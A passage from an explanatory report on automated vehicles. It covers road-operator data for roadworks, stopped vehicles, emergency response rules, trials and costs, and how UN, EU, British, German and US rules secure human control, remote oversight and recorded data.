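CEDR's researchers call this approach "distributed ODD attribute value awareness" (ODD stands for operational design domain). The operator sends a measurement, and each vehicle determines whether it can operate in those conditions, because automated driving systems have different limits. A car that relies only on cameras may have to stop in fog that a car with radar can drive through.

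The measurement also has to be recent. Visibility can change significantly within about a minute, so the station has to send updates more often than that. But a system should not react to every brief change, because stopping immediately when visibility drops below the limit for a moment could be more dangerous than driving on.

How early the information arrives determines what people and the vehicle can still do about it.

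| When the information arrives | Remaining options |
|---|---|
| Before the trip | Choose another route, leave later, send a different vehicle, or tell the driver which part they will have to drive |
| Minutes ahead | Divert, tell the driver when to expect the handover and repeat the reminder, or have a remote operator choose a parking area |
| Seconds ahead | Issue a takeover request at Level 3, or perform a minimal risk manoeuvre at Level 4 |

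Carreras and colleagues estimate that vehicle sensors cover 200 to 300 metres of the road ahead, and that data from the road can extend this to 700 or 800 metres. At 100 km/h, the longer range would just cover the 722 metres that the slowest driver in the Southampton takeover experiment needed to resume control.

### A roadworks closure from planning to response

Roadworks are difficult for automated vehicles because they make stored maps out of date. According to *Work Zone Management for Light Vehicles* (2025), an American fact sheet, roadworks also change the lanes, disrupt the markings and hide other vehicles and pedestrians.

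CEDR's study describes a motorway with two lanes and a hard shoulder. Workers need the left lane, so traffic has to use two narrower lanes laid out over the right lane and the hard shoulder, at no more than 70 km/h. Combined with a Nordic trial that Alkim and Guy describe, the example gives this sequence:

1. The road operator plans the closure. Its contract with the roadworks company specifies what the company has to do, which can include supplying data.
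2. The operator publishes the location, the speed limit and the lanes that will stay open.
3. The contractor sets out the cones and signs and reports where they are. In the Nordic trial, a unit on a truck with a crash cushion sent the warning directly from the site.
4. A roadside radio unit receives the warning and passes it through a data exchange to the carmaker's servers, which send it to the car. The servers also receive the traffic authority's own roadworks data.
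5. The automated driving system checks whether it can handle the site.
6. The car drives through, takes another route or issues a takeover request.
7. The contractor reports any change to the layout, and the operator withdraws the notice when the work ends.

The fifth step depends on how much detail the car receives. If it receives only a warning of roadworks ahead, a system that cannot handle them has time to arrange a handover. If it also receives the speed limit and a list of open lanes, the system may be able to continue. The most detailed version adds the position of barriers and a recommended path, which may have been recorded by vehicles that have already driven through.

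If the notice arrives 2 km before the site, a driver travelling at 100 km/h has 72 seconds to prepare. This is slightly longer than the minute drivers had in the Nottingham experiment on the CHAT routine.

### When the notice is late, wrong or unread

Without the notice, the car might detect the first cones from 250 metres away, which leaves 9 seconds. An average driver can take over in that time, but a slow one may not be able to. A Level 4 car that cannot handle the site would normally try to stop on the hard shoulder, but here the hard shoulder is carrying traffic, so the car may have to stop in one of the two narrow lanes.

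Notices can be wrong because a contractor started late, moved the cones or finished early. A closure can also appear in the wrong place. In a test on a closed circuit in West Virginia, a roadside unit broadcast a lane closure to vehicles. The US Department of Transportation's *Traffic Control Messages Broadcast via Roadside Units* (2026) draws the lesson that developers need ways to find and resolve differences between satellite-based maps and the detailed maps that automated driving systems use. A motorway lane is roughly 3.5 metres wide, so a mismatch of that size would put the closure in the next lane.

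CEDR's researchers expect vehicles to drive safely on their own sensors and to treat road data as a supplement. So if the data show an open lane but the cameras show cones, the car should rely on the cameras. The choice is harder when the data show roadworks but the lane looks empty, because there may be workers just beyond the cameras' range. Slowing down is sensible, but if most such warnings turn out to be out of date, carmakers will have a reason to ignore them.

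The US Department of Transportation's *Researchers Examined the Lane-Changing Behavior of Drivers* (2025) warns that automated driving systems may be unable to interpret electronic message signs, which would leave them with less information than a human driver has. The underlying Federal Highway Administration study (2025) used a driving simulation to test how people respond to warnings of a closed lane. Its findings support sending digital alerts alongside the signs.

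However, a car needs a receiver to get a digital alert. In 2018 the European Commission prepared a law that would have based roadside communication on one short-range radio standard. Telecommunications companies and carmakers objected that the choice was too restrictive, and member states did not approve the law in 2019. Some regions, including parts of Austria, have installed radios that use the standard anyway, but a car without a matching radio has to get the same warning over the mobile network.

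### Stopped vehicles

Road operators may have to deal with a vehicle that performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. CEDR's study describes a draft international standard that ranks the ways the vehicle can stop. The best option is to stop on the shoulder or in a parking place, followed by the slowest lane the vehicle can reach, then its current lane. If it can no longer follow its lane, the last option is to stop in a straight line. The vehicle should brake at less than 0.4 g, well short of an emergency stop, so that following traffic has time to react.

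The researchers want the vehicle to report its location and lane, why it stopped, what type of vehicle it is, and how many people are inside. Traffic managers could then warn other drivers and send the right recovery truck. Repeated stops in one place would also show the operator where to repaint markings or add a sensor. But when the study came out, nobody had standardised these messages, and authorities and manufacturers had yet to agree on when a vehicle must send one.

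Once the vehicle has stopped, a person has to move it. A driver on board can take over if the vehicle still works, and a remote operator may be able to guide an empty one to the shoulder. If there is no shoulder nearby, a crew will probably have to remove it.

CEDR's researchers thought it very unlikely that many vehicles would stop at the same time and place, because their systems have different limits. This argument is less reassuring in a city where one company runs most of the automated vehicles, as the San Francisco blackout showed. An earlier European project, TransAID, proposed that the road operator schedule takeover requests so that vehicles approaching the same obstacle do not all hand over control at once.

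### Emergency scenes

Police officers and firefighters may need to clear a street within minutes, so advice is not enough. In July 2026, NHTSA said it had found a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from the vehicles' makers, as Moon reports in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (2026).

California has the most specific rules of the American measures below.

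| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's emergency response rules | Require a 30-second response to calls, access to manual controls, and compliance with exclusion zones | Binding since 1 July 2026 |
| California's penalty for obstruction | Penalises companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes | New rule, reported in October 2026 |
| Texas's robotaxi rules | Require a licence and an emergency response plan | State regulations, reported in June 2026 |
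| AV Emergency Response Coordination Act | Would set national standards to keep automated vehicles from impeding emergency operations | Federal bill, introduced by July 2026 |

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* summarises the first set of rules, and Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* gives the date they took effect. The other entries come from Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026), EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) and ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

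In a large California fire, local emergency officials would first send the company a geofencing directive, an electronic instruction that marks out an exclusion zone. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that a company whose vehicles breach the zone may have its permit restricted or suspended.

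If a vehicle is still in the way, an officer can call the company on a two-way link, and someone has to respond within 30 seconds. The 53-minute call during the San Francisco blackout came before this rule applied. The officer can also move the vehicle using its manual override. Companies have to update their plans for dealing with first responders every year. The rules also cover training, because firefighters need to know how the override works.

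The two-minute limit applies to directing the fleet, and clearing a street may take longer. At 30 km/h a car covers a kilometre in two minutes, but in a traffic jam it may not move at all. The exclusion zone works best if officials set it up before traffic builds. It also depends on the company's control room, because the order goes to the company rather than to each vehicle.

The 30-minute threshold for penalties is lenient. It would cover the car that delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes during the blackout, but not a 20-minute delay, which can also be fatal.

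### Trials in Europe and the United States

ASFINAG and Abertis Autopistas each chose about 20 km of motorway as a test site, roughly 1% of the roads they ran in Austria and Spain. The Austrian site, near Graz, had cameras, radar and 12 electronic signs. In 2018 Carreras and colleagues rated it capable of level C support, and its radar could also provide some of the traffic data needed for level B. The Spanish site was due to get 100 sensors and at least 10 roadside radio units, enough for level C. Researchers used both sites for INFRAMIX, a European project on lane assignment, roadworks and bottlenecks in mixed traffic. The 2018 paper describes what an operator can install, but was published too early to report how automated vehicles responded.

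ASFINAG has since added the ISAD classification to its road database. FAME mentions that a section's level could in future rise or fall as conditions change, for example if a roadside sensor fails.

In the Nordic roadworks trial, a warning passed from a truck to a car through equipment run by several organisations. Alkim and Guy use this chain to illustrate a method for rating an operator's readiness. In their example, the operator has good fixed roadside units but is poorly prepared to use mobile ones, and that weakness alone makes the service unfeasible.

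The largest American project in this group is run by PennDOT, Pennsylvania's transport department, which received $8.4 million in federal funding to test automated vehicles in roadworks. The US Department of Transportation reports that the team developed 17 scenarios and planned live road tests of three, using communications equipment and detailed digital maps. By 2025 engineers had tested ways of detecting and driving through roadworks in more than 20 scenarios specified by the state, in simulation, on a closed track and on public roads. They concluded that vehicles could safely get through a wide variety of sites, and their evidence included video demonstrations.

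A demonstration can show that a roadworks message arrives and that a vehicle responds, but 20 km of motorway has too few crashes to show whether the messages prevent any. California is studying whether standardised roadworks data can reduce crashes, which is closer to what operators need to know. Caltrans' *Effect of Using Standardized Work Zone Data to Improve Work Zone Safety* (2026) gives an end date of April 2027 for the study.

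### Cost, coverage and the carmakers' preference

Operators do not know what this would cost. DiREC, a European research project with a budget of about €600,000, tried to help them compare the costs and benefits of digital services. Alkim and Guy report that the team found it very hard to establish actual costs because several contracting parties share them. The project's tool rates cost only as low, medium or high.

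One reply is that operators already own much of the equipment. In 2018 Autopistas had 500 electronic signs, 630 cameras and 100 weather stations on its Spanish roads, so reaching level C would partly mean publishing data it already had. CEDR's researchers advise operators to invest only where a condition is frequent or serious enough, vehicles would use the data, and nobody else can supply that data. Participants at a 2023 conference suggested that going digital would probably save operators money in the long run, but Alkim and Guy give no figures.

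Coverage will remain uneven, since sensors that pay for themselves at a busy junction may never do so on a quiet road. Harrer (2019) argues that automated vehicles will have to be able to drive on level E roads anyway, and that better-equipped sections add comfort, safety and capacity. Requiring vehicles to cope with level E roads is sound for safety, but it weakens the case for spending on the higher levels. It also does not help a Level 3 driver whose car hands back control each time the support runs out. Carmakers regard such fragmented operational design domains as a critical problem. Some conference participants therefore preferred full support in a small area, such as a commuter route, to partial support everywhere.

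Manufacturers would rather build vehicles that need no special infrastructure. Several years ago they often asked for clear lane markings, but by 2023 those at the conference said they no longer needed to. Their caution about outside data is reasonable, because a vehicle that depends on it is at risk when the connection fails. But a car's sensors cannot detect that a tunnel 2 km away has just closed. Road data are most useful for this kind of information, and a car that does not receive it can still rely on its sensors.

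Carmakers will base driving decisions on road data only if they trust the data to be correct, reliable and secure. Alkim and Guy discuss a neutral third party that would collect and check the data for carmakers and road operators, but expect this to take time. It would not settle how much responsibility road operators are willing to accept for data that affect safety. To meet the tracing condition, the contractor, the operator, the data service and the carmaker would have to agree before a closure begins which of them checks the data and is responsible for mistakes.

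## Regulatory requirements for human control

Laws and approval rules can impose duties on everyone who builds, sells, runs or drives an automated vehicle, whereas an agreement between companies, such as one on who checks a roadworks notice, binds only those who sign it. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish direct control, such as an operator's ability to override the machine, from indirect control, which is how far people can trust the machine to perform. Rules for Level 2 cars rely mainly on direct control, while those for driverless vehicles rely almost entirely on tests, records and a company that is accountable for the result.

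### What is in force in December 2026

In Europe, an authority approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA intervenes afterwards, mainly through investigations and recalls.

Many technical rules come from a United Nations forum in Geneva that works under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for this. On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted identical rules for automated driving systems under both treaties, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

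Neither version binds manufacturers yet. The 1998 version, Global Technical Regulation 26, takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. The 1958 version is UN Regulation 185. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month, but a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, Regulation 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027.

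| Rule | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | Level 2 systems | In force since September 2024, but its 02 series is not |
| EU distraction warning | New cars with a driver | Extended to all new cars in July 2026, with more time planned for some small makers |
| UN Regulation 157 | Level 3 on motorways | In force since January 2021 |
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving systems generally | Adopted by the forum, not in force |
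| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Approval of fully automated vehicles | In force, amended in March 2026 |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Self-driving vehicles in Great Britain | Passed, but the safety principles were still a draft in September |
| German Road Traffic Act | Driverless vehicles in approved areas | In force since 2021 |
| US federal safety standards | All new vehicles | In force, with exemptions |

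Simmons & Simmons' *Autonomous vehicles* calls the national rules within Europe a patchwork and reports that use in the EU generally remains limited to Level 3 automation.

### An attentive driver

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers "driver control assistance systems", which are broadly Level 2 systems, and the driver remains responsible at all times. The European Commission notes that the regulation applies in the EU only if a manufacturer chooses to fit such a system.

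The original version of the regulation sets these requirements:

- **Hands.** If the driver lets go of the wheel for more than five seconds, the car has to ask for hands back on it.
- **Eyes.** If the driver looks away from the road for five seconds, the car has to ask the driver to look back.
- **Warnings.** If the driver doesn't respond, the warnings become more insistent and then tell the driver to take over. If that fails too, the car brings itself to a stop.
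- **Lockout.** A driver who repeatedly fails to stay engaged loses the system until the car is next restarted.

Ford's Mach-E had the same five-second limit on single long looks, which did not catch the brief glances just before the San Antonio crash.

Later revisions allow the car to do more on its own. A supplement proposed for the 01 series would let a car on a motorway-like road omit the request to hold the wheel if the driver's gaze meets certain criteria. According to *UN R171* (2026), a page on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, the 02 series covers manoeuvres that the system starts by itself away from motorways or while the driver's hands are off the wheel. In return, manufacturers would have to improve driver monitoring, run a safety management system, and report safety-critical events to the approval authority.

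Delegates sent the 02 series to a vote in June 2026. Countries have six months after notification to object to an amendment, so the series could not have taken effect by early December.

An overtaking manoeuvre that the car starts by itself is harder to supervise than one the driver requests. The driver has to notice the manoeuvre, judge a gap they did not choose, and correct the car, even though their hands may be off the wheel. Norway's delegate welcomed the stricter monitoring but warned that the changes may bring these systems too close to automated driving systems. China's delegate asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each phase added new uses and was not meant to correct safety defects, which did not answer China's question. The chair of the parent committee said the committee would welcome safety data from any delegation.

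Avenoso (2026), the head of the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, argues in *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* that the EU has in effect removed many limits on assisted driving without a matching change in how it monitors safety.

Names also matter, because owners overestimate what these systems can do. In November 2026, Tesla renamed "Full Self-Driving" as "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* (Salisbury, 2026) reports that Germany's transport minister had called the old name misleading and that the company needs votes for approval across the EU. The British Act lets the government reserve certain marketing terms for vehicles it has authorised as self-driving.

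A separate EU rule, which applies whether or not any automation is on, requires new cars to warn a driver who looks down or away for more than 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or above, or more than 6 seconds at lower speeds. In practice, this takes a camera. EU law also requires the system to be closed, keep no more data than it needs, and give third parties no access, which partly addresses the privacy objection to cabin cameras. A Council of the EU document describes extra time for makers of small-series and special-purpose vehicles.

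### A timed handover

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads. It lets the driver stop watching the road, so it has to specify how the driver resumes control. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. Since January 2023, a revised version has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes.

While the system is driving, it has to check that the driver is belted in, in the seat and available. The driver counts as available if the system has detected at least two signs within the past 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the car's controls. If the signs are missing, the car warns the driver and, at most 15 seconds later, issues a takeover request. These checks establish that the driver is awake, which is much less than Regulation 171 requires of a Level 2 driver.

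The handover then has a fixed order:

1. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the request has to come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if nobody responds. For an unplanned one, it has to come as soon as the system detects the problem.
2. The system keeps driving, and may slow down.
3. After 4 seconds at most, the warning becomes more insistent.
4. If the driver has still not taken over, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It can start at once if a severe failure leaves no alternative.
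5. The car switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s².

The distance this takes depends heavily on speed. The following figures assume that the car does not slow down during the 10 seconds.

| Speed | Distance in 10 s | Braking at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

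Vehicle sensors cover perhaps 200 to 300 metres of road. At 60 km/h the whole sequence fits within that range, but at 130 km/h it needs far more road. A car that meets a sudden obstacle at motorway speed therefore has to brake or swerve by itself, and the regulation requires it to be able to. The 10 seconds help only when the system knows about a limit in advance. Even then, the car would stop before a driver as slow as the slowest in the Southampton experiment took over.

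Regulation 185 will extend well beyond motorways. It applies to cars, buses, lorries and some small four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). For features that still rely on a user as the fallback, the system must verify that the user is ready before handing over control, and bring the vehicle to a safe state if nobody responds, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by the security company AUTOCRYPT.

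Several delegations already want to tighten this. In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council submitted a set of amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs lists. They would have the vehicle:

- warn the driver through more than one sense until the handover is over
- suspend films, games and other activities that the vehicle itself provides
- reduce its own steering and braking gradually, and take back full control if the driver is not driving safely
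- check that the driver is physically in a position to use the controls and has responded appropriately
- end the handover and stop the vehicle if the driver is not ready in time.

The same countries point out that the adopted text does not clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins. If an advance notice such as "prepare to drive in one minute" counted as the start, a manufacturer could appear to offer a long handover period while giving the driver little time after the actual request. None of these amendments is in force.

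Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 systems will strengthen requirements on user training and information to prevent misuse. By June the draft was complete and going through approval, according to 王 (2026) in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*. Unlike a rule that sets a number of seconds, these requirements make the driver's understanding part of the rules for the automated driving system.

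### A named responsible body

The British Act divides responsibility more explicitly than the UN rules. The government can authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. A Level 2 car fails that test, so its driver has the same legal liability as the driver of an ordinary car.

Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer. This company must be of good repute and have the money and ability to meet its obligations. It is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test in service. It also names an individual who is answerable for the safety information it gives the government. Withholding this information or giving false information can be a crime.

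Where a vehicle may need a human to take over, the person in the driving position becomes the "user-in-charge". While the vehicle drives itself, this person cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. They must still be fit to drive and remain responsible for matters such as insurance. They lose this protection if they ignore a takeover request beyond the time allowed.

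This removes much of the unfairness of blaming the nearest human, at least for vehicles that qualify. It also means that the length of the takeover period can affect criminal liability, since a driver who needs eleven seconds when the vehicle allows ten could be liable for what happens in the eleventh. The Act requires the period to be long enough but leaves its exact length to later rules and to each authorisation.

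Authorisation also depends on a Statement of Safety Principles, which must aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The draft covers traffic rules, hazards, predictable behaviour and the protection of vulnerable road users. *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from the transport technology industry body ITS UK, supports the draft as a foundation but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a nearly identical standard in the UN rules. Neither phrase specifies how large a gap a vehicle should leave behind a cyclist. Negotiators put a guidance document for the UN rules before the forum in November 2026, partly so that authorities would apply the rules consistently, according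 to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

EU law is clearer about who is responsible for technical compliance than about who is criminally liable. For automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) makes the manufacturer solely responsible for meeting the technical requirements, whoever runs the car park. It also requires an operating manual that names the responsible persons and assigns their tasks. *Regulating driving automation in the EU* argues that the EU has pursued a technological standard while leaving out criminal law. Even if a manufacturer meets every technical requirement, national courts must still decide after a death who, if anyone, committed a crime.

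Naming a company does not by itself satisfy the tracing condition. The British Act comes closer than most laws because it requires an assessment of whether the company is capable and makes an individual personally liable. However, that liability covers the information given to the government, and the individual need not be someone who could have prevented a particular crash.

### Remote oversight

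The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) allows for a "remote intervention operator" but does not require one for every vehicle. It also limits what the operator may do. The operator can activate or deactivate the system, request a minimal risk manoeuvre, change the route, and confirm a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes while stationary. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the operator can ask the vehicle to move itself to a better place at no more than 6 km/h.

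The EU regulation does not allow the operator to drive the vehicle. Someone can drive it by remote control for maintenance or after a minimal risk manoeuvre, but only at up to 6 km/h, from within 10 metres and with the vehicle in direct sight. In the United States, Tesla lets remote staff steer a car at up to 16 km/h, which would fall outside the operator's role as the regulation defines it.

If the manufacturer's safety concept relies on a remote operator, the vehicle needs cameras showing its interior and surroundings, an audiovisual link that passengers can use to call the operator, and powered doors that the operator can open. Passengers must be able to request a stop whether or not the safety concept relies on a remote operator.

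Under the regulation, a vehicle must stop after a collision and may not resume normal operation until its own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that it is safe. Allowing the vehicle's checks alone is a weak point, because a check that looked only for mechanical or software faults would have missed the woman trapped under the Cruise taxi in San Francisco.

Germany gives the oversight role to a natural person. Under amendments to its Road Traffic Act that took effect in 2021, a vehicle without a driver needs a technical supervisor, who has to:

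- assess and approve an alternative manoeuvre when the vehicle proposes one
- deactivate the vehicle when its signals require it
- contact the passengers and arrange what is needed for safety after it has stopped itself.

The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. The vehicle's keeper, often a transport company, must make sure that someone performs these duties. Together with the technical qualifications mentioned earlier, these duties bring this law closer than the others to meeting the tracing condition, because one identifiable person must have both the knowledge and the duty to act. But the supervisor depends on the vehicle to signal that it needs help, and may not learn of a problem in time if the vehicle fails to detect it.

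Britain instead plans to license companies. A vehicle that can complete a journey with nobody in charge on board will need a licensed operator to oversee it and respond to problems. The operator must be able, as an organisation, to deal with breakdowns and other incidents, so employing somebody in a control room will not be enough on its own.

The UN rules are less settled. A British paper from October 2026 found that countries use different terms for remote support, and sorted them into four groups: disabling the system remotely, managing a fleet, assisting a vehicle and driving it. Britain wants to agree on definitions before considering requirements for vehicles whose expected remote support does not arrive. The European Commission has proposed a recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. Both proposals address what went wrong in the San Francisco blackout.

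### Recorded data

A court or regulator can establish who was in control only if the vehicle kept a record. Regulation 2022/1426 requires a fully automated vehicle to record events such as:

- when the system was switched on and off
- each request to a remote operator, and each input from one
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre
- a minimal risk manoeuvre, and whether the vehicle reached a safe state
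- collisions and failures.

Each entry includes the position, the date, the time to within a second and, where appropriate, the reason, so an investigator can work out roughly how long a vehicle waited for an answer. It also identifies the software installed at the time, which matters if the manufacturer has updated it since the crash. The manufacturer has to protect the data against tampering, and investigators must be able to retrieve them even when the vehicle has lost power.

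The regulation also has limits. When storage is full, new data replace the oldest. A separate download from the crash recorder covers at least the last 30 seconds but leaves out the date and anything that identifies the vehicle or its owner. Leaving these out protects privacy, but police who want to know which remote operator gave an instruction will need the fuller record or the company's files.

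In May 2026, negotiators on the UN rules went further and proposed that vehicles store images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

In the United States, the most important federal requirement is crash reporting. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 systems. In 2026 it asked for approval to extend this for three years, with lighter requirements that focus on safety-critical information. This would reduce the burden on companies, but NHTSA found patterns in Autopilot crashes partly by comparing hundreds of them, and a narrower set of reports could make future patterns harder to find.

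### Checks after sale, and the charge that the public is the laboratory

An authority cannot test every situation that an automated vehicle will meet, so the newer rules depend less on a single examination before sale. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese delegate told the UN forum that its drafts rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is the manufacturer's structured argument, with evidence, that its vehicle is safe enough.

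In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) argues that the EU has turned the approval of automated driving systems into a continuing experiment on the public. Eriksson reasons that nobody can fully inspect how these systems will behave in an open environment, even with access to their code. Regulation 2022/1426 therefore confines each system to an operational design domain and tests how the whole system behaves in chosen scenarios rather than how particular components work. It also moves much of the checking onto public roads and into the period after sale, so that testing and deployment merge. Eriksson concludes that approval never resolves the risks, because authorities and companies keep adjusting both the rules and the technology afterwards.

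Under the regulation, manufacturers set the boundaries of the operational design domain and define the acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, taking account of accident data and the performance of careful human drivers where data exist. The vehicle must not increase risk compared with a manually driven one in similar conditions, but nobody can establish this with confidence for a new vehicle that has hardly driven.

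Regulators have always learned from crashes after vehicles go on sale, as recalls of ordinary cars show. Banning automated vehicles until their risks were fully known would also prevent anyone from collecting the evidence needed to assess those risks. The EU has kept deployment fairly small by limiting registrations to 1,500 a year for each type of fully automated vehicle. Its March 2026 amendment prepares to lift this limit only for automated valet parking, where the speed cannot exceed 30 km/h.

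These replies justify learning on the road, but they don't address consent. A passenger chooses to enter a driverless vehicle, but a cyclist beside it has not agreed to take part. An experiment on people who have not consented needs at least a clear rule for stopping and results that outsiders can examine. Under the regulation, safety data go to approval authorities rather than to the public. The motoring federation FIA supports the UN rules, but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls them a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology".

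In a paper submitted in October 2026, Japan warns that when one AI model handles everything from perception to driving decisions, regulators have little insight into the system's decisions, may be unable to reproduce its behaviour and will find it hard to trace the cause of an accident. Japan proposes to identify the issues before deciding whether these systems need their own requirements.

### Vehicles without a steering wheel

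American safety standards do not ban driverless cars. Waymo's vehicles have steering wheels and pedals, so they can meet standards that assume a human driver. The maker of a vehicle without these controls has to obtain an exemption from those standards.

On 30 July 2026, Amazon's Zoox announced that it had received the first exemption for commercial use of a robotaxi designed without manual controls. *NHTSA Exempts Zoox for Driver-free & Steering-Wheel-Free Paid Rides* (Walford, 2026) reports that the exemption covers eight federal standards, including those on brakes and windscreen defrosting, and lets Zoox deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. An August 2025 exemption had allowed only demonstrations and free rides. Zoox planned to charge for rides in Las Vegas first because it still needed permits from two state agencies in California.

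NHTSA may go beyond individual exemptions. Earlier in July its head, Jonathan Morrison, questioned in a television interview whether driverless cars should need manual controls, according to Popa. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes research into how 81 federal standards apply to new vehicle designs. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that some respondents to a separate request for comments told the agency that requirements for manual controls may impede automated vehicles. Until NHTSA changes the standards, a vehicle like Zoox's needs an exemption.

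The American idea of removing the driver's controls would apply to vehicles that nobody on board is supposed to drive, while the EU's driver-facing camera is for cars that somebody does drive. Popa presents the two as opposite approaches, but the EU itself exempts fully automated vehicles from driver availability monitoring. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the UN forum has also prepared 92 proposals to amend 88 regulations to fit automated vehicles. One proposal would let authorities approve vehicles with no manual controls under the UN steering rules.

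EU and US federal rules differ mainly in what they require in place of a driver. The EU regulation specifies what a remote operator may do and what the vehicle must record, while US federal rules have no equivalent. NHTSA is updating its guidance on automated driving systems and may include chapters on remote assistance and dealing with emergency responders, but the guidance is voluntary and the comment period runs until July 2027. Binding duties on operation come mostly from the states, so a company that operates in several may face different duties in each. In 2020, Firlej and Taeihagh already found that federal policy no longer assumed a human driver, while some states still required one for safety. California now requires permits and a rapid response to emergency services, and its police can report a driverless car's traffic violations to the company.

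### Control plans and recertification

Two proposals mentioned earlier go further than these rules. Calvert and colleagues want companies to produce an action plan that names the people whose reasons the vehicle should follow and the people who understand the vehicle and are accountable for it. The experts at the Delft workshop wanted certifiers to examine software updates after a vehicle is sold.

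None of the regulators discussed here requires a plan under that name. The nearest equivalent is the operating manual in Regulation 2022/1426. The manufacturer has to submit it with the application, and the authority attaches it to the approval certificate. It describes:

- the expected roles of the owner, the transport company and any operators
- the conditions in which the vehicle may run
- the maintenance that it needs
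- what each party, including public authorities, has to do when something fails.

The manual covers about half of what a control plan would. It sets out what people should do but doesn't require proof that they can do it, for example that one remote operator can answer the expected number of requests in a power cut. It also assigns people to meet the vehicle's needs, whereas a control plan would start with people's reasons and assess whether the vehicle serves them. Regulators could supply much of what is missing by adding these points to the manual, which manufacturers already have to write.

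Regulations require recertification after some software updates. UN Regulation 156, which the EU applies to automated vehicles, requires the manufacturer to have an approved process for managing updates. For each update, the manufacturer assesses whether it affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval. If it does, the manufacturer must return to the authority, which can extend the approval or require a new one. The manufacturer can release other updates without an outside check. The 02 series of Regulation 171 would apply Regulation 156's system of software identification to driver assistance.

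Under this arrangement, the company makes the first judgement. This works for a new menu or a corrected map, but less well for a neural network, because retraining it to handle roadworks may also change how it responds to cyclists, and the engineers may not know. Japan's concerns about systems built around a single model are especially relevant here. The United States has no approval to renew, so NHTSA normally examines an update only after problems appear.

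Industry's recorded concerns are mostly about burden, confidentiality and clarity. During the UN negotiations, the carmakers' association OICA and the suppliers' association CLEPA submitted a proposal on the confidentiality of safety reports. OICA submitted others on keeping simulation data and on what companies disclose about their personnel, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. Companies have a fair interest in protecting their designs from competitors, but the approval authority needs the data to judge an update.

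A full examination of every update would also delay repairs. Tesla's quick fix for its video games, for example, would have reached drivers later if an authority had needed to test it first. A more workable rule would let manufacturers release urgent fixes at once and require an independent check soon afterwards. Updates that add a new manoeuvre, extend the operational design domain or shorten a warning would need prior approval, because they change what a driver or remote operator must be able to do.

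## Testing whether a system is under human control

Authorities need a way to test human control so they can tell whether drivers are still able to do their part after a software update. Tracking and tracing, the two conditions of meaningful human control, do not specify what to measure. Researchers have tried a list of properties, a scoring table, interviews with drivers and a simulator experiment. Most of this work comes from overlapping teams at Delft University of Technology, so agreement between the studies is not independent support.

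### Four properties and how to check them

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, propose four properties that a system of people and AI should have. They brainstormed ways to achieve tracking and tracing, drawing on engineering, philosophy and design. The list is therefore a reasoned proposal, and nobody has shown that it is complete.

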